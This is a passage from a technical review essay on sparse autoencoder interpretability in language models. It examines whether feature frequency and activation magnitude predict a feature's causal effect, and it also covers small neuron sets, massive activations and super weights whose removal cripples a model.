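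But average loss on ordinary text is only one possible trait. B's total effect could be very large if the trait were the loss on passages about B's subject, or whether the model answers a particular kind of question correctly. The average is useful to someone who wants to shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, but checking whether the model will do something harmful in an unusual situation requires knowing what happens in that situation. Even a rare feature can be active often in a widely used model. If B fires on one token in 100,000, it will fire about 10,000 times in a billion tokens.

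A feature's frequency also depends on the text. If a user writes only about B's subject, B might be active on one token in 50, and its average effect would be 0.1 nats, 500 times A's. A species can likewise be common on one shore and rare on another, but a user can change a feature's frequency by typing something else.

A test on a small random sample would usually miss B. Kaneko and colleagues used 10,000 tokens to test whether their SAEs preserved the model's output, and in a sample of that size B has about a 90% chance of never being active. Its measured effect would then be exactly zero. This may matter little when comparing methods on typical text, as Kaneko and colleagues did, but such a sample is unsuitable for finding rare features with strong effects.

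### Differences between a feature and a starfish

The formula $p \times e$ holds because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) defines an ablation as subtracting the feature's own activation from the SAE's description of the token, so when the activation is zero there is nothing to subtract. If researchers instead replace the feature with its average value, as some do, the tokens where it was inactive change too, and the formula no longer holds. Removing starfish, by contrast, has effects even at times when none would have been feeding, because the barnacles and mussels keep spreading. A network with fixed weights processes each text from scratch, so the effect of an ablation does not build up from one text to the next.

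The effect of removing a feature can build up within a text, however, because attention lets a change to a feature on one token alter the predictions for many later tokens. Suppose removing a feature raises the loss by 0.01 nats on the token where it is active and by another 0.01 nats on each of the next 200. The total increase from one firing is 2.01 nats, about 200 times the increase on the first token alone. The formula still works if $e$ includes the later increases, which researchers have to measure, and if the effects of separate firings add up.

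The effect of an ablation can go further when a model writes its own text, because each token it produces becomes part of its input. If an ablation changes the first word of an answer from "no" to "yes", the rest of the answer will probably follow from "yes", even if the feature is never active again. This is closer to the mussel bed, where an early change alters the conditions for everything that comes later. An ablation test on a fixed text misses this effect because the model's output doesn't change the text.

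A single value of $e$ can also hide differences between contexts, just as starfish matter more on exposed shores than on sheltered ones. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features from a small model, Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the model's scores for the next token. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. Features tied to a fact, such as the country a city belongs to, more often had effects with a recognisable pattern. Features that support an operation, such as copying an earlier word, had effects scattered over many directions. The researchers think this is because the word to copy changes each time. Two features with the same average effect may therefore behave very differently, and a feature measured on a few prompts may have a different effect on others.

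The largest difference is that researchers create a new set of features each time they train a dictionary, whereas ecologists study species that already exist, even if they sometimes disagree about where one ends and another begins. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their dictionary of about one million features, two in the dictionary of four million, and eleven more specific ones in the dictionary of 34 million. As a hypothetical example, suppose the original feature was active on one token in 10,000 and had an effect of 0.5 nats per firing. If it splits into eleven features that are equally common and never active together, each is active on one token in 110,000. Each still has an effect of 0.5 nats per firing, but its average effect across all tokens is an eleventh of the original feature's. A frequency cutoff could then exclude all eleven, even though the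 model has not changed.

Splitting may not be permanent. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a model has a definite set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, a broad feature that splits as a dictionary grows should reappear alongside its narrower versions once the dictionary is large enough. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in every larger one, and some broad features did disappear and return. This is good evidence that part of a dictionary reflects the model and not just the training run, although they did not test models that predict text. As a dictionary grows, a feature's frequency could therefore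 fall when the feature splits and rise when the broad version returns.

Two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model several times from different random starting points, and ranked the features by how much ablating each one raised the loss. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

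They traced this to the dominant direction, the one that carries most of the variance. Many different sets of features can add up to that direction, and each training run arrives at a different set. Each feature in the set also points partly in other directions, and these parts cancel out when all the features are present. Removing one feature upsets the cancellation and makes the output worse. In four models, removing only the part of a top feature that lay outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

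Thus, the features that looked most like keystones in these dictionaries, the 1% with up to 66 times their share of the total effect, were mostly accidents of training. Ablation can still lead us to misjudge importance, because it measures the effect of removing an entry from one particular dictionary. But when Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. The two Gemma models they tested, where that direction is less dominant, did not have the problem to begin with.

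### Concepts that have no feature

Even a researcher who ablates every feature in the dictionary, instead of ranking features by activity, can overlook something important, because the dictionary may have no feature for it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. They treat training as allocating a limited number of dictionary entries. In the simplest case, a concept that appears on a share $p$ of tokens adds 1 unit of training loss per appearance if it has no entry, and a smaller amount, $\lambda$, if it has one. Giving it an entry therefore reduces the average loss per token by $p(1-\lambda)$, which is smaller for rarer concepts.

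Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1, the dictionary has room for two entries, and three concepts appear on 20%, 1% and 0.001% of tokens. The savings are 0.18, 0.009 and 0.000009, so the rarest concept gets no entry. Its effect on the model's output isn't part of the calculation, since the SAE's training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features. A concept with a large magnitude would save more per appearance, which could make up for some of its rarity, but a strong effect on the output would not.

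Common concepts can also take up more than one entry. Some features are continuous shapes, such as a circle, rather than single directions, and an SAE can keep reducing its loss a little by covering the shape with more entries. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues with one such feature, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features. They could not tell whether this happens in real models. In some of their tests with more realistic shapes, extra entries soon stopped helping, so the problem may be mild.

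Real dictionaries fit the simple account. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, and compared this with how often each name appeared in the training text. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was roughly one token in 12 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. The invented feature B, at one token in 100,000, would probably have an entry in any of the three dictionaries, but might not in a dictionary of 65,000 features like the ones Hoang and colleagues studied.

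The researchers also found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them and name streets in many. The search may have missed some, since it considered only the five most active features for each name. The dictionary may also represent a borough through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for New York state would together identify. The SAE would then represent the city, but nobody could ablate it alone, because removing either feature would also affect other cities.

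*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) looked for image-model features that matched each of a list of labelled concepts in photographs of birds. For purple underparts, none of the four images retrieved showed a bird with them. Very few of the photographs showed purple underparts, and the researchers think the SAE had too few examples to form a feature for them.

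Researchers rarely know the full list of concepts in a real model, so they cannot say exactly what a dictionary has missed. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activity from 16,384 known features. But its rarest features have a base frequency of one in 2,000, 50 times that of B, so a dictionary could do well on this benchmark and still miss much rarer concepts in a real model.

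A researcher using an SAE can ablate only the features in its dictionary, whereas an ecologist can remove an unfamiliar animal from a plot before anyone has named it. A concept missing from the dictionary gets no ablation score, and its absence from a ranking is easy to mistake for evidence that it doesn't matter. Olah thought that features rarer than some threshold might be impossible to resolve without a major advance in methods.

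Training on text in which the concept is common partly solves the problem. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposed specialised SAEs because ordinary ones represent rare concepts in a particular subject poorly. Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts that this should help, since a dictionary recovers whatever is most common in its training data. But someone first has to suspect that a rare concept matters and collect text about it.

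## Whether frequency and magnitude predict causal effect: the measurements

For concepts that have an entry in a dictionary, several groups measured in 2026 whether the most active features also have the largest effects. The correlations they found range from clearly negative to almost perfectly positive, mostly because the groups ranked different things and defined an effect differently.

Doubts about judging a unit by its activity are older than SAEs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from networks that classify images. They found that a unit's selectivity, meaning how much it responds to one class, such as cats, more than to others, was a poor predictor of the damage from removing it. Selectivity differs from frequency and magnitude, but researchers measure all three by recording activity, without intervening.

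### Frequency across a body of text

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* most directly tests whether frequently active features are more likely to be causal. It scores each feature's effect on the output using the gradient, across 20 SAEs of four types, and counts features above a cutoff as causal. The predicted rank correlation was above 0.70, but the measured correlation was 0.24 overall. It was +0.74 for TopK SAEs and between −0.70 and −0.10 for the other three types, where rarely active features were more likely to count as causal.

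TopK differs because it keeps only the strongest features on each token. Suppose five features have magnitudes of 9, 7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on some token. A standard SAE counts all five as active, while a TopK SAE with k = 2 keeps the first two and sets the rest to zero. A feature that is often weakly active therefore has a high frequency in a standard SAE and a low one in a TopK SAE. The researchers' score multiplies the gradient by the magnitude, so it favours strong activations, and the frequent features in a TopK SAE are those that are often strong.

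These correlations may rest on very few data points. The paper describes them both as correlations across 20 SAEs and as a relation between a feature's frequency and whether it counts as causal. If each SAE supplied one point, the correlation for each SAE type used about five. The reported values of −0.70 and −0.10 are consistent with this, since a rank correlation over five points without ties is always a multiple of 0.1. The correlations would then compare whole dictionaries, and a negative one would not show that rare features within a dictionary matter more.

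The paper's main experiment used seven dictionaries for one layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, ranging from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, a 64-fold increase. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of features active on more than one token in 10,000 rose 15.6-fold, from 15,973 to 249,566. The number that counted as causal rose only 4.35-fold, from 328 to 1,427, so the causal share of active features fell from about 2% to about 0.6%.

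One explanation is that the model uses a limited number of directions to produce its output, and the extra features mostly describe activity that has little effect. But feature splitting could produce the same pattern, because the narrower features may each fall below a fixed cutoff. The researchers suspected splitting when the number of causal features fell to 171 in the third dictionary before rising again.

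The 4.35-fold figure also depends on the cutoff, which the researchers set so that 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary passed. With a cutoff a tenth as high, the number of causal features grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active ones, and with a cutoff three tenths as high, it grew 12-fold. An appendix reports growth of 4.0 to 4.7-fold for cutoffs from a quarter to four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold figure.

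The number of causal features also depends on how many features are active per token. The main experiment kept the average number active per token the same across its seven dictionaries. In another set of SAEs, where that average could rise with dictionary size, the number of causal features grew from 328 to 28,801. The main experiment is good evidence that a feature can be active without scoring high, but weak evidence about how many features matter.

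### Attribution scores and how far they agree with ablation

Both results depend on attribution scores, not ablations. In the earlier invented example, feature B has a magnitude of 2, and each unit of magnitude adds 2 points to the lead of the closing quotation mark. The gradient is 2, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4, which equals the measured effect because the example assumes a linear relationship. If each unit instead added 2 points above a magnitude of 1 but only 0.5 below it, setting B to zero would reduce the lead by 2.5 points, but the score would still be 4.

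An attribution score includes magnitude as a factor, so ranking features by attribution partly ranks them by magnitude. Averaging the score over tokens also makes it depend on frequency, because a feature scores zero wherever it is inactive. Some positive correlation between activity and attribution would therefore be unsurprising, which makes the negative correlations more interesting if they are real.

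The researchers checked their scores against activation patching, which replaces a unit's activity with its value on another input. The rank correlation was 0.838 for 1,000 randomly chosen features and above 0.95 among the 5% with the highest scores. The correlation with ablation was much weaker, at 0.36 when they set features to zero and 0.19 when they set them to their average. The 0.19 correlation is not distinguishable from zero.

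It is unclear how much weight to give the two ablation results. They appear only in a caption, while the validation appendix gives only the patching result. They are also surprising, since the gradient multiplied by the magnitude directly estimates the effect of setting a feature to zero. The sample was probably small, because a correlation of 0.36 with the reported p-value of 0.01 implies about 50 features. But if the results are right, we can learn little from the correlations with frequency about what ablation would find.

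In another control, the researchers replaced the trained part of the SAE that decides which features are active with a random one, and kept the feature directions. Nearly all 16,384 features became active, and 3,040 counted as causal at the same cutoff, up from 328. The count therefore depends heavily on how many features are active, and it does not show that each counted feature represents something the model uses.

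Two other studies found much closer agreement between gradients and ablation. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated single features in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B while the models did simple tasks, such as naming a country's language or a word's opposite. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model.

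*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) reports 303 ablations in the model Pythia-410M. For each feature, Picozzi chose in advance a set of tokens that the feature seemed to affect. The attribution score had a rank correlation of 0.987 with the size of the change in the model's preference for those tokens.

In both studies, the researchers specified an output and compared the predicted effect with the measured one, one text at a time. *Causal Dimensionality* instead averaged over general text and measured the change in all of the model's next-token probabilities. Gradients are less suited to that measure.

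### Magnitude where a feature is active

The lead of one word over another can rise or fall, so its gradient usually gives a useful prediction. Researchers usually measure the total change in the next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing changes and can only rise from there. If a model gives two words 50% each and an ablation changes this to 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005 nats. A change to 60% and 40% is twice as large but gives about 0.020 nats, four times as much. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its slope at the starting point is zero and the gradient alone predicts no effect.

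Picozzi therefore used the curvature, which describes how fast the divergence grows as the activity moves away from its original value. If a feature has magnitude $f$ and direction $d$, setting it to zero moves the activity by $-fd$, and the predicted divergence is

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f^2 s, \qquad s = d^{\top} G\, d .$$

The matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small move in any direction on that text, and $s$ is the sensitivity along the feature's direction. The predicted divergence is 0.08 nats for a feature with a magnitude of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.01, and 0.2 nats for one with a magnitude of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.1, so the feature with the smaller magnitude has the larger predicted effect.

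The formula squares magnitude, so magnitude would give a perfect ranking if every feature had the same sensitivity. Across the 303 ablations, magnitude alone had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the measured divergence, compared with 0.997 for the curvature prediction. The gap was 0.101, with a 95% interval of 0.069 to 0.136. Sensitivity therefore varied between features, but not enough to reverse most of the ranking by magnitude.

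This is good evidence that magnitude predicts effect when a feature is known to be active, but the test was narrow. Picozzi used one SAE on one layer of a fairly small model. Only 57 features were active in the test texts, so the 303 ablations include many repeats of the same features in different texts. The formula also holds best for small changes. In separate tests that pushed the output in a chosen direction, a prediction based on the same approximation overstated the measured result more as the push grew. The ratio of measured to predicted fell from 0.92 for the smallest pushes to 0.76 for the largest.

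### Why both results can hold

Picozzi ranked pairs of a feature and a text in which the feature was active. *Causal Dimensionality* looked at frequency and average effect over a body of text. Magnitude can predict the effect of each firing well even when frequency is a poor guide to the average, as in this invented example of two features with the same sensitivity of 0.01:

| Feature | Frequency | Magnitude when active | Effect per firing | Average effect |
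|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 8% | 1 | 0.005 nats | 0.0004 nats |
| Rare | 0.1% | 10 | 0.5 nats | 0.0005 nats |

Ranking the two features by magnitude gives the correct order on any token where both are active. The rare feature also has the larger average effect, although it is active 80 times less often, so ranking by frequency gives the wrong order. If the rare feature were active on only one token in 10,000, its average effect would be 0.00005 nats, and ranking by frequency would give the correct order.

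Frequency and average effect can be negatively correlated only if the effect per firing rises faster than frequency falls. If the negative correlations in three types of SAE are real and hold between features, rare features must have strong effects when active. This would be the closest thing to a keystone pattern in these measurements, but the evidence for it is weak.

The two results may also have a simpler connection, because Picozzi's SAE was a TopK SAE with 32 active features per token, and TopK was the only type for which frequency and causal membership were positively correlated. Testing whether magnitude predicts effect as well in other types would require the same ablations on a standard SAE, where many features are weakly active.

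Picozzi's result is most useful to someone who already has the text of interest, because it doesn't help in choosing which texts to examine. If a model gives a strange answer to a question, it is reasonable to start with the features that are strongly active there. Magnitude has also worked as a filter for individual neurons. Researchers have looked for unusually high activation and found small sets of neurons whose removal disables a model.

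### Features that follow a behaviour without causing it

To study a specific behaviour, researchers often look for features whose activity rises and falls with it, and then intervene on them. Guo and colleagues tested this practice. Suppose two features always have the same magnitude, but the output depends only on the second. A regression of the output on the first will find a strong relation, yet changing the first will not affect the output. Ecologists who compare natural samples without removing a species have the same problem.

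Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activity in a way that the observed texts never do, no statistic computed only from the observed activity and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the effect without further assumptions about the model. This was the normal situation in their experiments. They grouped prompts by task, answer and length, which left at most eleven prompts in each group they tested, and nearly all of a typical intervention lay outside the variation in those prompts.

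In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. A statistical method for finding important features ranked one feature first and another 23rd out of 39. Setting the first to zero changed the model's activity four times as much as setting the 23rd to zero, but it hardly changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised the probability to 40.3%, so that feature had been lowering it. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common the problem is.

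Across the four models, a regression predicted the right sign in only 17 to 35% of single ablations. The comparison is somewhat unfair to regression because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the regression used only the final token of each prompt. In three of the models, it predicted almost no effect for about a third of the selected features even though the gradient predicted a noticeable one, mostly because those features were never active on the final token. When the regression used all the tokens, most of these near-zero predictions disappeared, but it still overstated effects.

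The selection method also changes which features researchers use. Guo and colleagues looked for the feature with the largest effect when they steered the model by adding some of the feature's direction to its activity. Across 28 combinations of a model and a group of prompts, the gradient ranked that feature first in 16, the statistical method in 3 and the regression coefficient in 1. The gradient did best, but it still failed to rank the strongest feature first in 12 cases.

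Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*, distinguished features that describe the input from features with a clear effect on the output. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. When they discarded features with a low output score, steering became two to three times as effective. A feature that is active on every mention of a country may therefore be a poor choice for making a model talk about that country.

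High frequency does not show that a feature is useless, either. Some SAE features are active on a large share of tokens, and researchers have often suspected that these are a fault of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of them have recognisable roles, such as tracking position in the text or adjusting how spread out the model's predictions are. When they removed the directions these features covered from the model's activations and trained new SAEs on what remained, few frequently active features appeared, which suggests that such features come from the model rather than from SAE training. A feature that constantly adjusts the model's predictions would resemble a dominant species more than a keystone.

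Even without an SAE, how much of a network's activity represents a feature can also mislead us about how much that feature affects the output. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that networks represent simple features more strongly and consistently than complex ones. For example, whether an object is red is simpler than whether exactly one of two conditions holds. A network can learn to report both accurately, so that both matter equally to its output, while the simple one accounts for much more of the variance in its activity. Ranking features by variance would put the simple one first, and an SAE that has to reproduce the activity with a few features would also gain more from representing it.

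A feature can also match a concept and still be inactive when the concept is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) built a small artificial network that had to fit 32 known concepts into 8 dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on the network's activity and matched each concept to the SAE feature with the most similar direction. Researchers often count a concept as found if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, is at least 0.90. They usually ignore the sign, so a feature that points in the opposite direction also passes.

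In Bal's better SAE, all 22 concepts passed. For two of them, though, the matching entry was never active when the concept was present, so setting it to zero had no effect. Both matches had a cosine similarity above 0.999. Each of these concepts shared a line with another concept that pointed the opposite way. The SAE had learned one entry for each line, and entries can't be negative, so each entry responded to only one of its two concepts. When Bal steered with the same entry in the negative direction, the missing concept appeared in the output, whereas ablation alone would have suggested that the entry was unrelated to that concept.

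The headline figure in Bal's abstract is too high. The abstract says that up to 77% of matches passing the 0.90 test are inactive in a worse SAE, but that figure is 17 of all 22 matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as above 0.90. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 3 of the 18 matches that passed (17%) were inactive. Bal also tried 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2. Only 7 had a good match, and 1 of those was inactive. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

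An ablation effect of zero can therefore mean either that a feature does little or that it was never active during the test. Bal separates the two cases by reporting both each feature's effect and how often it was active. Other researchers could easily do the same, which would help most with rare features.

### Other ways to rank features

If activity doesn't reliably predict a feature's effect, the simplest alternative is to ablate every feature, but that takes too many runs of the model. Curvature does not by itself reduce the computation much, because predicting the effect of one feature on one text takes about as much as ablating it. Picozzi's method can also approximate the matrix $G$ for a whole text, using one backward pass (a run of the gradient calculation) for each possible next token it includes. That could take hundreds of passes per text, but a researcher could then reuse the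 matrix for every feature active at that point.

Attribution scores take much less computation than ablating every feature, because one backward pass gives the gradient for all features at once. For a million features and a thousand texts, a researcher would need a few thousand passes instead of a billion, and could then ablate only the features with the highest scores. In tests by Guo and colleagues, sets of up to ten features chosen this way changed the answers to new prompts more than sets chosen by correlation or regression, for every model and task. The advantage over the statistical method in the Turkish example was less consistent, and that method did better on average in Gemma-2-2B.

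Attribution becomes unreliable for large interventions. Guo and colleagues found that it predicted the effects of steering almost perfectly for small steps, and predicted them well when they pushed a feature to its highest observed magnitude. At five times that magnitude, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half its size for most features.

The best predictor also depends on which effect the researcher measures. In Picozzi's experiment, attribution was the best predictor of how much an ablation changed the model's preference for the chosen tokens. It was much worse at predicting selectivity, the share of the total change in probability that fell on those tokens, with a correlation of 0.506. Picozzi also tested a ratio, the square of the predicted effect on the chosen tokens divided by the predicted divergence. It had a correlation of 0.935 with selectivity but only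 0.525 with the size of the effect. Attribution would therefore be more useful for finding what drives an answer, and the ratio for changing one behaviour without disturbing others.

The choice of text matters even more. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, identified 56 features that a small model, Pythia-70m, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. *Causal Dimensionality* tested whether attribution would find them. On sentences about agreement, the top 1% of features by attribution included 24 of the 56, and the top 5% included 55. On general text, the ranking found only 4% of them, or about two, because the same features had few opportunities to affect the model's output.

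Liu and Deng rank features using the network's weights, without running the model on any text. They multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score the next token, to find which tokens the feature would make more likely if nothing later in the network interfered. They flag a feature if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its influence falls on only a few tokens. For example, one feature in Gemma-2-9B favours words such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

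To test the predictions, Liu and Deng took 100 flagged features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and found the text on which each was most active. They set the feature to zero and recorded the change in the score of its top token. They did the same with an unflagged feature of matched size that was active at the same position. The flagged feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was 0.8 to 7.1 points for flagged features and 0.02 to 0.13 for unflagged ones.

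This shows that the weights correctly predict what a flagged feature does, and that two features of similar size can have very different effects on the same token. But Liu and Deng measured each pair on the flagged feature's own token, and the unflagged feature may have had a large effect on other tokens, so flagged features may not matter more overall.

The method also leaves most features unranked. On average across layers, it flagged 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. Many unflagged features may work through later layers, such as by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. The method would miss these features even if the model depended on them heavily, because they would not favour any recognisable group of tokens.

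## Small sets of neurons whose ablation disables a model

Most single-feature ablations change a model's output only slightly, but some ablations stop a model from working. In each of 19 open models, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*) found a small set of neurons, usually under 0.2% of the total, whose removal cut the model's scores on four benchmarks to zero. They call these "keystone neurons" but do not mention the ecological definition.

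### How Ji and colleagues searched

Ji and colleagues count each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron. Multiplying a row by the list of numbers coming in for a token gives one number, the neuron's activation on that token. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes the rows and columns of the attention matrices. By this count, Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons.

The search starts with the model writing full answers to four prompts: a general-knowledge question, a maths problem, a programming task and an arithmetic problem in Chinese. For each answer, the researchers average the absolute value of every neuron's activation over the answer's tokens. Within each matrix of each layer, they list the most active neurons for each prompt and keep only those on all four lists. With a 1% cutoff, for example, a matrix of 4,000 neurons would have 40 on each list, and perhaps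 25 of them would be on all four.

They then rank the remaining neurons by activity and mask the most active ones by setting their output to zero, increasing the share they mask until the model fails.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the resulting set has 90 neurons, or 0.0072% of the total. Masking them reduced the model's scores to 0 on general knowledge (from 71%), maths (from 50%), multilingual arithmetic (from 79%) and programming (from 53%). Masking 90 random neurons changed each score by about two points at most.

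The set depends little on which prompts are used. Ji and colleagues repeated the first stage with five groups of prompts and measured the overlap between two sets as the number of neurons they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap ranged from 74% to 97% across models. All the prompts came from the same four benchmarks, so very different text might give a different set.

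The size of the set is less stable. It has 151 neurons in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B and 6,400 in the version trained to follow instructions. Ji and colleagues think this training mostly enlarges a set that already exists. But they tried only a few sizes per model, so some of the difference may come from the gaps between the sizes they tried.

### Controls, and some harm from random masking

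In an appendix, Ji and colleagues test simpler explanations. To check whether the keystone neurons matter only because they belong to especially important matrices, they masked equal numbers of random neurons within a single type of matrix, which did little harm. Masking the neurons with the largest weights did more damage, especially in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the maths score fell from 75% to 11%, but no score reached zero. They also masked increasing numbers of random neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All four scores reached zero only when they had masked about 144,000 neurons, 1,600 times the size of the keystone set.

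Ji and colleagues did not mask neurons that are about as active as the keystone set but fall outside it, such as those that made the list for three prompts out of four. I think this would have been the most useful control, because without it, it is hard to tell whether high activity alone accounts for the damage. They also masked the 90 keystone neurons only as a set, so one or two of them could be causing most of the damage.

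Random masking sometimes lowered scores too. In Qwen3-8B, masking 126 random neurons cut the maths score from 94.2% to 63.8%, while the other three scores hardly moved. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, random masking cut the maths score from 94.6% to 58.0%, possibly because both models write long worked solutions, so slight damage on each token has many chances to spoil the answer. The paper does not report how much the results varied between random sets, so an unlucky draw could also be responsible. In either case, the maths score is fragile for some models, so a large drop in it is weak evidence that the masked neurons are special.

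### What a score of zero measures

Ji and colleagues also measured perplexity. A value of 16 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. Lower is better. Benchmark scores and perplexity sometimes give very different impressions of the same damage:

| Model | Neurons masked | General-knowledge score | Perplexity on web text |
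|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 126 keystone | 0% | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 48% | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 563 random | 46% | 501 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 563 keystone | 0% | 521 |

Masking its keystone set reduced Qwen3-8B's task success to zero, yet the model could still predict ordinary text fairly well. Its perplexity rose from 15.7 to 19.5, which means that the probability it gave the right token fell by about a fifth on average. In the smaller DeepSeek model, random masking raised perplexity almost as much as keystone masking did, but it barely lowered the general-knowledge score.

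This is probably partly because researchers measure perplexity on a fixed text, whereas in the benchmarks the model continues from its own output, so its mistakes can build up.

The score of 0 on the general-knowledge test is also below the 25% or so that a model would get by picking at random among the four options. This means the masked model almost never produced an answer the scoring program could read. It may have lost its knowledge, or only the ability to write a legible reply.

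Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found even smaller sets, of 3 to 45 neurons, in 21 models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they masked seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it answered every simple question they asked, including one about the capital of France, with a row of backslashes. It also scored zero on all seven benchmarks.

### Massive activations and single influential weights

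Similar collapses were known before either study. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few of the numbers that tokens carry between layers are enormous. They call a number a massive activation if it is above 100 and roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. The model's massive activations appear only at positions 1415 and 2533 in each token's list of numbers, and only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break.

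Setting these four numbers to zero at one layer made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, while setting four ordinary numbers to zero did no harm. When Sun and colleagues instead set the original four to their average values, they measured no change, with perplexity on one body of text at 5.47 before and after. They concluded that massive activations act as constants that hardly depend on the text.

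*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight, which it calls a super weight, could raise perplexity a thousandfold. Apple, where the researchers worked, reports that Llama-7B has just one, and that removing thousands of other unusual weights, including larger ones, barely affects the model. The researchers located super weights by looking for spikes in activation, which were a better guide than weight size.

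The two findings are consistent. The super weight that Apple lists for Llama2-7B writes to dimension 2533 of the token's hidden state, one of the two dimensions where Sun and colleagues found massive activations. The one for Llama2-13B writes to dimension 4743, where they also found massive activations.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removals in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. Removing the weights at the published locations raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in all five models where they did this. In five other models, they chose the largest weights themselves, and removing those had no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse is not universal, but those models could equally have super weights that a search by size does not find.

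They also saw the reverse of the Qwen3-8B result. Removing the super weights of OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on a science test fell only from 73% to 61%. The researchers took whichever of the four options had the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, so the model didn't have to write anything. Whether a model "collapses" therefore depends partly on how researchers score it.

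### Why massive activations arise

More recent work explains fairly well how massive activations form. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, in the part that processes each token separately, and finds such a layer in models of different sizes and families. The activations persist because later layers add to the existing values instead of replacing them. The pattern may not be universal, since *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier findings that massive activations appear suddenly in LLaMA2 but build up over many layers in Phi-2 and OPT. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) narrows the cause to a single number in the layer's input. When that number is extreme enough, a few columns of one weight matrix dominate the layer's output, and those columns already have the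 shape of a massive activation.

The function of massive activations is less clear. Attention in later layers concentrates on the tokens that carry them, a pattern called an attention sink. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with constants built into its attention, massive activations did not develop. This suggests that the activations supply a constant that the standard design lacks.

Other results suggest a looser link between massive activations and attention sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changing how a model rescales its activity can eliminate massive activations while leaving the attention sink in place. The researchers regard massive activations as a by-product of a common design that lets values build up without limit. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers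 before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. Holding these activations at zero or at their median had an effect on the sink that depended on the model's architecture.

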